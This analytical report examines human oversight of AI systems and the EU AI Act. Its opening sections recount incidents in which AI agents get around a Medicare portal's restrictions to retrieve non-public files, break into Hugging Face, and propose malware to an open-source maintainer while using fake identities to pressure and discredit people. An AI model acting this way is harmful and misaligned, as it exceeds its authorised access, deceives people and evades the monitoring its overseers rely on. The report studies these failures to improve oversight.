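In June 2026, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government seems to have noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline that draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

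In an internal test without the usual safeguards of its public models, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got around the Medicare web portal's restrictions and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

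The delays were much longer than the act itself:

- OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later.
- It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, after another 29 days.
- The agency's security staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, because OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox that they checked once a day.
- They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

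An Australian government health portal refused an OpenAI agent's requests before the agent got around the restrictions. If either organisation had passed such refusals to a person, someone might have stepped in. The prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

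OpenAI discovered the activity in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. This slower, systemic kind of oversight worked in that staff learned from one incident what to look for in old records, but it came far too late to stop the agent.

In August, OpenAI could still have warned the agency, which could then have closed the weakness before anyone else used it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning before finishing its investigation.

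The Australian government blamed OpenAI for the delay, and a taskforce is to consider whether anyone committed a crime. Neither OpenAI incident has an obvious individual to blame, because no one person had the job of watching each agent, as the safety driver in Tempe had the job of watching the car. That is the only reason a moral crumple zone is less likely.

### The maintainer who refused

A human reviewer stopped an agent in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI had given agents a security challenge with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the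 maintainer refused.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, helped the maintainer by warning that the proposed code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent then tried to discredit him using a fake account.

Several conditions made it easier for the maintainer to intervene. In an open-source project, code from a stranger has no effect until a maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer could prevent the harm by doing nothing. There was no deadline, and waiting another week would have done little harm. The code was open to inspection, and someone who suspected it could run it on an isolated machine, as AISI reports a member of the public did.

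Demir also based the warning on a look at the code separate from the maintainer's own review and could point to something specific, whereas the agent's fake supporters only added pressure.

Malicious contributions are a familiar danger in open-source software, so maintainers already have good reason to be suspicious of strangers. That precaution also covered an AI agent, and the maintainer did not have to predict that one would invent people to vouch for its code. The programmers who missed silent defects were in a different position, because the code came from an agent they had asked for help. The maintainer might also have been less careful with code from a trusted assistant.

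This was a success for a person the agent targeted, not for the people running the agent. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI wasn't watching them closely enough to notice until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

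### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show in detail how oversight failed or succeeded on one occasion. They are much less useful for estimating how often it fails, partly because readers already know the outcome.

It is hard to judge whether the on-call staff responded poorly to the alert of 27 June, given the information they had, because OpenAI's report does not give the number of alerts that led to nothing. The alert looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows what happened at Hugging Face two weeks later. Suppose the security team had received 200 alerts about such tests that quarter, and three were early signs of a real break-in. Those three would stand out in hindsight, but at the time, stopping the test for every alert would have meant 197 unnecessary stops. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then staff knew that agents had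 taken control of a service.

Accounts of the same events also differ in tone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, while OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Both descriptions are compatible with the dates, but those dates come from OpenAI. The company commissioned an independent analysis from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three earlier warnings fall outside that period. The Tempe investigation is stronger evidence in this respect because the NTSB is independent of Uber and examined the company's decisions over many months.

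The delays between act and discovery are also a misleading sample, because they cover only incidents that someone eventually discovered. AISI took about three days to notice its agents' behaviour, while OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to Hugging Face and up to 54 to record the Medicare incident. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, and anything it finds will have gone unnoticed for longer.

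The largest gap in incident records is harm that people prevented. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. In one of them, a safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane and hit a parked car. If the driver had avoided the parked car too, the intervention would not have been listed. A count of crashes therefore cannot show how many crashes safety drivers prevented, or what share of the software's errors they caught.

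The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, different pilots flew the same 737 MAX with the same fault. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew used switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Their success became widely known only because of the crash. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out both the stall warning and their use of the switches. The next crew took over the aircraft with the fault still present, without learning what had worked.

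## What providers and deployers must be able to show

Under the AI Act, providers and deployers should have evidence, before any harm occurs, that human oversight works. They can test oversight of foreseen errors by planting some and counting how many the overseers catch. They can't plant errors that nobody has thought of, so evidence that overseers would catch unexpected errors has to be less direct. How much of this evidence they need depends on what Article 14 requires.

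### Result or design

Lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to take suitable steps towards it. A courier must deliver the parcel, while a doctor must treat the patient properly but does not guarantee a cure. Article 14 contains wording that supports reading it as either kind of duty.

Several phrases in Article 14 suggest that providers only have to design for oversight. Paragraph 1 requires that people "can" effectively oversee the system. Under paragraph 2, oversight "shall aim" to prevent or minimise risks, and under paragraph 4 the provider must enable people to monitor the system and intervene. The provider doesn't choose or supervise the overseers, so it would be odd to hold it responsible for how well they perform. Where the legislators wanted a specific result, they stated it, as in the rule that nobody may act on a biometric identification until two people have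 confirmed it. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, likewise describes Article 14 as imposing design and information duties on providers and operational duties on deployers.

The main reason to read the requirement as demanding a result is the word "effectively", which would add nothing if a stop button and a manual were enough. Paragraph 2 also gives oversight a purpose, and measures that leave the risk unchanged do not serve it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) treat effectiveness as the legal standard and argue that the requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to assess whether the measures worked.

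Even on the design reading, the provider must show that people can oversee the system effectively, which is a question of fact. A carmaker is at fault if most drivers can't reach the brake pedal, but not if a driver forgets to brake. Similarly, a realistic test in which suitable overseers missed nearly every error would probably show that a provider had breached Article 14, but one missed error would not. This seems to be the most defensible reading, though no court has ruled on it because the duties do not apply yet.

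On this reading, a provider has to show that overseers would have a fair chance of catching an unexpected error, but doesn't have to promise that they will catch any particular one. To have that chance, overseers need facts about the case that do not come from the model, enough time to compare those facts with the output, and someone to tell when the two don't match.

### Proving that overseers knew about their bias

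Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, an ability that is especially hard to prove. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only bias the Act names in connection with oversight, although people can also distrust a system too much.

Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and courts can make findings about states of mind, as they do when they decide whether a defendant acted with intent. Because awareness is meant to reduce the bias, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest asking whether the bias occurred and treating its occurrence as possible evidence that someone failed to raise awareness effectively.

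That is difficult too, because a legal case usually concerns one decision or a few. Suppose a recruiter rejects a good applicant whom the system had ranked low. She may have followed the ranking blindly, or read the CV and made the same mistake independently. Researchers can tell these apart only by comparing many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting such an experiment for a court would usually cost too much. A standard test for automation bias might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well a comparable test for unconscious prejudice, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

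Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. A psychologist could examine the training, the screen design and the time stamps in the logs. If a recruiter processed 60 CVs in ten minutes, the expert can say that she did not assess them properly, even if the expert does not know which rankings were wrong. This method can expose careless oversight, but it is of little use for judging a careful recruiter who missed an error because nothing on her screen revealed it.

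Sometimes people also disagree about what the right outcome was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider sets a fairness threshold. Each group's selection rate must be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 percent. The overseer may still consider the selection fair, and the provider's threshold does not bind her, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

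The example is also too small. The most even way to divide seven invitations between ten women and ten men is four to three, so any system would fail this test. If the system selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A provider that sets a threshold should therefore also state the minimum number of applicants needed to apply it.

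The Act also mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides on workload, training and whether staff must answer for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible to read the deployer's duty to assign competent and well-supported overseers together with Article 14, which would require deployers to deal with the causes they control. Without this interpretation, a provider could print a warning in the manual, a deployer could set an impossible workload, and neither would clearly have broken the rule on awareness.

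Laux and Ruschemeier expect that some providers will only print the warning. A provider might also encourage overseers to reject outputs too readily, since the Act warns only against excessive trust. The additional mistakes would then harm the deployer and the people affected.

### Checklists and experiments

An auditor can assess human oversight with a checklist or an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two methods.

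A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has been trained, and whether someone has told her about automation bias. It is quick and cheap, but an auditor could tick every box for an overseer who catches nothing. A longer list doesn't solve this, because there is always more to include, such as particular skills or a maximum shift length. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. An organisation could later defend whatever it did as the best possible option.

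In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record which errors they detect and correct. This measures what the law is concerned with, but it requires people trained in research methods, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, and whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

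The experiment also has to be large. If recruiters catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 36 to 81 percent. Measuring it to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors. At a realistic error rate of 5 percent, recruiters would have to review 2,000 CVs. Planting errors more densely would save time but make the recruiters more alert than in normal work.

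Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It might be better to choose the method according to how much the system's safety depends on the overseers. If a provider's risk assessment assumes that they will catch a certain share of errors, the provider should measure that share. If the system would be acceptably safe without them, a checklist may be enough.

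In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a simple version of the experiment (AESIA, 2025). Providers would build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how staff respond. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct this. The guide restricts the mode to test environments, because an error planted in live use could lead to a wrong decision. A deployer could still plant errors in staff's normal work if the software held back every affected decision, just as Anthropic made sure that its dangerous commands never ran.

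Forced errors can be more like unexpected ones if the person who invents them has not seen the overseers' instructions. The test then measures how well overseers cope with errors that are new to them. Any detection rate a provider claims for errors that are new to everyone is a guess, because nobody can measure it.

### The European standard

The European standard on human oversight is unfinished, which leaves companies less sure what to test. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards for the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed under Article 40 of the Act to meet the requirements the standard covers.

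The standard on human oversight is still a draft as of early October 2026, so it gives no such presumption. It was going to share a document with logging and transparency, but it now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The next step depends on the national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive, in which case comments from the enquiry will go into the next version. The first version could therefore be published with weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

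The draft could also fail, as another AI Act standard did at first. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft standard on quality management received 1,288 comments and too few votes in an enquiry that closed at the end of January. Even so, CEN-CENELEC announced its publication by the end of July.

The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, suggests that the standard will be more than a checklist. It lists sections on both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Another section sets limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures, which could stop providers from leaving too much to deployers. There is also a section on cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time.

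The standard groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review. Retrospective review matters for unexpected errors because an alert goes off only for a condition that someone has defined, while a person reading past cases can notice something new. The standard may help deployers less than providers, since DIN states that it is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

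There is also a draft international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. According to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), comments on it closed in February 2026.

### Fines and inspections

Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches Article 14 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 of the Act sets the same maximum for deployers that breach Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Member states decide whether and how much public authorities can be fined, so a city with a system like Smart Check might not be fined at all.

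Laux and Ruschemeier think authorities could also fine a provider for failing to enable awareness of automation bias, if they could prove the failure. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 percent of turnover. A provider that presents a guessed detection rate as a measured one would risk this second fine.

For most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system, compiles the technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system complies. No outsider checks the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. An independent body must sometimes assess remote biometric identification systems, and it must assess many medical devices that contain AI.

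Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and logs, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Anyone who has reason to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to them. Outside scrutiny will therefore often begin with a complaint or an incident, when test results from before the launch are stronger evidence than explanations written afterwards.

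A provider decides for itself whether its Annex III system qualifies for an exception from the high-risk class, for instance because the system only supports a decision that a person makes. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can make the system's output the real decision. If the provider claims an exception, the oversight duties do not apply, and no authority reviews the claim in advance.

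### Errors nobody could foresee

The AI Act does not punish a provider merely because its system made an error that nobody could have foreseen, but it limits what providers can call unforeseeable. Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes predictable human behaviour, and the Act describes people's tendency to rely too much on AI outputs. The provider of a CV-ranking system would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen busy recruiters rejecting the lowest-ranked candidates without reading their CVs.

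After the sale, the provider has to look for errors it did not foresee. Article 72 requires it to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The provider can therefore excuse an error as unforeseeable only until someone reports it or proper monitoring would have revealed it.

The provider must also report a serious incident to the authorities immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. In most cases the report is due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and widespread harm. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days after recording the Medicare incident, and a provider that took that long would miss the 15-day deadline. The deadline works only if monitoring detects the incident.

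The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive on fault-based liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so national law decides when a company is liable for negligence. Generally, the injured person must show that the company did not take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm.

Liability depends largely on how precisely someone had to foresee the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. EU countries have their own rules, but the same question arises for AI. A benefits office could foresee that a model tested on 1,000 cases would make some errors that the test had missed and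 wrongly refuse some claims, although it could not foresee that the model would fail for people from a merged municipality. A claimant could argue that reasonable care therefore included random checks and a working complaints process.

### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the injured person can't prove negligence, and it now expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that three countries had finished, twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress.

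An AI provider cannot escape this liability by showing that it took every reasonable precaution or that a human overseer was careless. If a defective diagnostic system and an inattentive doctor together injure a patient, the doctor's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient under the Directive.

Most countries, however, will keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Reed Smith says it protects manufacturers who prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to find the defect. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists nine countries that are keeping the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland does not allow it.

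The defence is narrower than it may sound, because the EU Court of Justice looks at the objective state of knowledge, not at what the manufacturer knew. For example, a drug-dosing system might fail for patients with a rare combination of two conditions that the provider never tested. Testing that combination would have taken an afternoon, but there may be millions of combinations, too many for anyone to test. Courts will have to decide whether a defect counts as undiscoverable when the test that reveals it is easy but nobody had a reason to choose it.

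Courts will also take into account a manufacturer's control over its product after the sale, for instance through software updates, according to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a summary of the German bill. A provider that could have corrected an error after launch will find it harder to defend itself by citing what it knew at launch. Under the same bill, courts will consider a product's ability to learn when they judge whether it is defective, according to Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem*.

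Records of oversight can become evidence in these cases. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* notes that courts may order a defendant to disclose testing materials and monitoring data. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that if the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Disclosure could discourage some companies from testing their overseers, since a poor result might help a claimant. But a company that doesn't test them has no results to show a court, and it may have trouble explaining under the AI Act why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

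The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, chiefly injury, damage to property and loss of data. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives bad career advice from a language model as an example of what the Directive doesn't cover. An applicant who loses a job interview because of a wrong ranking would usually have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or negligence.

### Justifying a system before using it

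Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks laws should demand evidence much earlier. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that requiring oversight anyway can do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for it.

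Green proposes that a government agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one for the decision is appropriate at all and that empirical evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The AI Act's counterpart, Article 27, is weaker. It requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. They do not have to prove that the oversight works, and nobody votes on the assessment.

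A practical objection to Green's proposal is that an agency can hardly test oversight realistically before the system is in use. Amsterdam ran a pilot to see how its corrected model behaved, and the model wrongly flagged real applicants. An agency can avoid some of this harm by running the model in the background while staff decide as before, then comparing its output with their decisions. This reveals many of the model's errors, but the agency needs an experiment with planted errors to learn how staff will behave once they can see the model's output.

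A more fundamental objection is that oversight is one safeguard among several and doesn't have to catch everything. Article 14 supports this view, since it requires oversight to address in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. If testing, oversight and complaints each catch half of all errors, and do so independently, only one error in eight gets past all three.

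The calculation fails if the safeguards all miss the same errors. The provider's tests, the overseer's instructions and her training may all come from the same list of known risks, so an error missing from that list can get past all of them. Random checks, complaints and limits on what the system can do don't depend on the list. The objection to Green is therefore sound for an organisation that has such safeguards and has checked that they work, but much weaker for one whose only answer to doubts about its model is that a person reviews the output.

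Green's test is also easier to pass when oversight matters less. If an agency can show that a system is acceptable even if overseers miss every unexpected error, it needs little evidence about the overseers' abilities. Otherwise, it needs evidence about those abilities that nobody can supply.

### A worked example: ranking CVs

Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks job applicants by their CVs. An employer that receives 10,000 applications a year plans to have recruiters read the 1,000 highest-ranked CVs and to reject the other 9,000 applicants automatically. The system would be high-risk because it is for recruitment. The table shows what the provider and the employer would reasonably do, which is somewhat more than the Act strictly requires.

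| | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Purpose, accuracy overall and by group, known kinds of error, oversight measures, and the conditions in which it tested overseers | Who oversees the system, how long they have for each CV, when they must override it, and who can suspend it |
| Test | Whether the rankings are accurate, and whether typical recruiters notice wrong ones | Whether its own recruiters notice wrong rankings for its own vacancies |
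| Monitor | Reports from all customers, including errors too rare for any one customer to recognise | Results by group, random checks of low-ranked CVs, complaints, and how often and how fast recruiters decide |

The employer should write down when recruiters must override the ranking, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did little about a bias even when they knew about it. AESIA recommends recording the system's proposal and the person's final decision. Without both, nobody can later tell whether the recruiters changed the outcome.

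Before the launch, the employer gives its recruiters 300 ranked CVs. The ranking is correct for 200 of them. For 50, it contains an error that the instructions describe, such as treating parental leave as unemployment. For the other 50, it contains an error invented by someone who had not read the instructions, such as mixing up the columns of a CV with an unusual layout. The recruiters object to 40 of the described errors, 15 of the invented errors and 10 of the correct rankings.

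The recruiters caught 80 percent of the errors that had been described to them and 30 percent of the new ones, and they objected to 5 percent of the correct rankings. Objecting at random at that 5 percent rate would have caught only 5 percent of the new errors, so the recruiters can recognise some errors that nobody had told them about. With 50 cases, the true detection rate for new errors could be from about 18 to 45 percent, and it would probably be lower in daily work, where errors are rarer.

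This is decent evidence that the recruiters are capable, but it does not show that the employer's plan provides effective oversight. The recruiters will read only the 1,000 highest-ranked CVs, so they will catch none of the errors among the other 9,000, which include the applicants the system wrongs most. If they read one in ten of the low-ranked CVs and noticed 30 percent of the unexpected errors in those they read, they would catch 3 percent of the unexpected errors among all the low-ranked CVs. A provider or auditor who tested only the recruiters' skill would not see how few errors the plan catches in this group.

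Random checks can show how serious the problem is. Suppose recruiters read a random 500 of the 9,000 low-ranked CVs without seeing the ranking, and find ten people they would have interviewed. That suggests about 180 wrongly rejected applicants a year, with a plausible range of roughly 90 to 330. If they found none, there could still be up to about 54. Recruiters also make mistakes, so a second person should read some of the same CVs.

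The checks can also reveal kinds of error that nobody's instructions mentioned. If several of the ten CVs have the same unusual layout, for example, the employer can tell the provider, search the other rejected CVs for that layout, and write to those applicants. This helps the applicants only if the vacancy is still open, so the employer should hold back the rejections until it has finished the checks.

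The best evidence of effective oversight would combine a test with errors unfamiliar to the recruiters, regular blind checks of low-ranked CVs, counts by group with enough applicants to be meaningful, and examples of problems that led to a change in the system. A high approval rate or a signed training certificate would add very little.

### When not to deploy

If the employer's recruiters object to wrong rankings no more often than to right ones, their review adds work and delay without protecting anyone, and the employer should not use the system as planned. Better training or a different screen might help, but the employer would have to test the recruiters again before relying on them.

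It should also refuse a system that comes without figures by group or without usable logs, since it needs the figures to detect a bias and the logs to reconstruct one. It should not go ahead if the remaining risk is acceptable only on the assumption that recruiters will catch most unexpected errors, because no experiment can support that assumption.

The employer could reject this plan and still use the system. Recruiters could read all 10,000 CVs and use the ranking only to decide which to read first. At three minutes each, that would take 500 hours a year instead of 50. Recruiters could also choose candidates as before and use the system only to suggest people they had overlooked, so that a wrong low ranking would not hurt an applicant's chances. Both options give up most of the time the employer hoped to save, because most of that saving came from not reading the CVs the system rejected.
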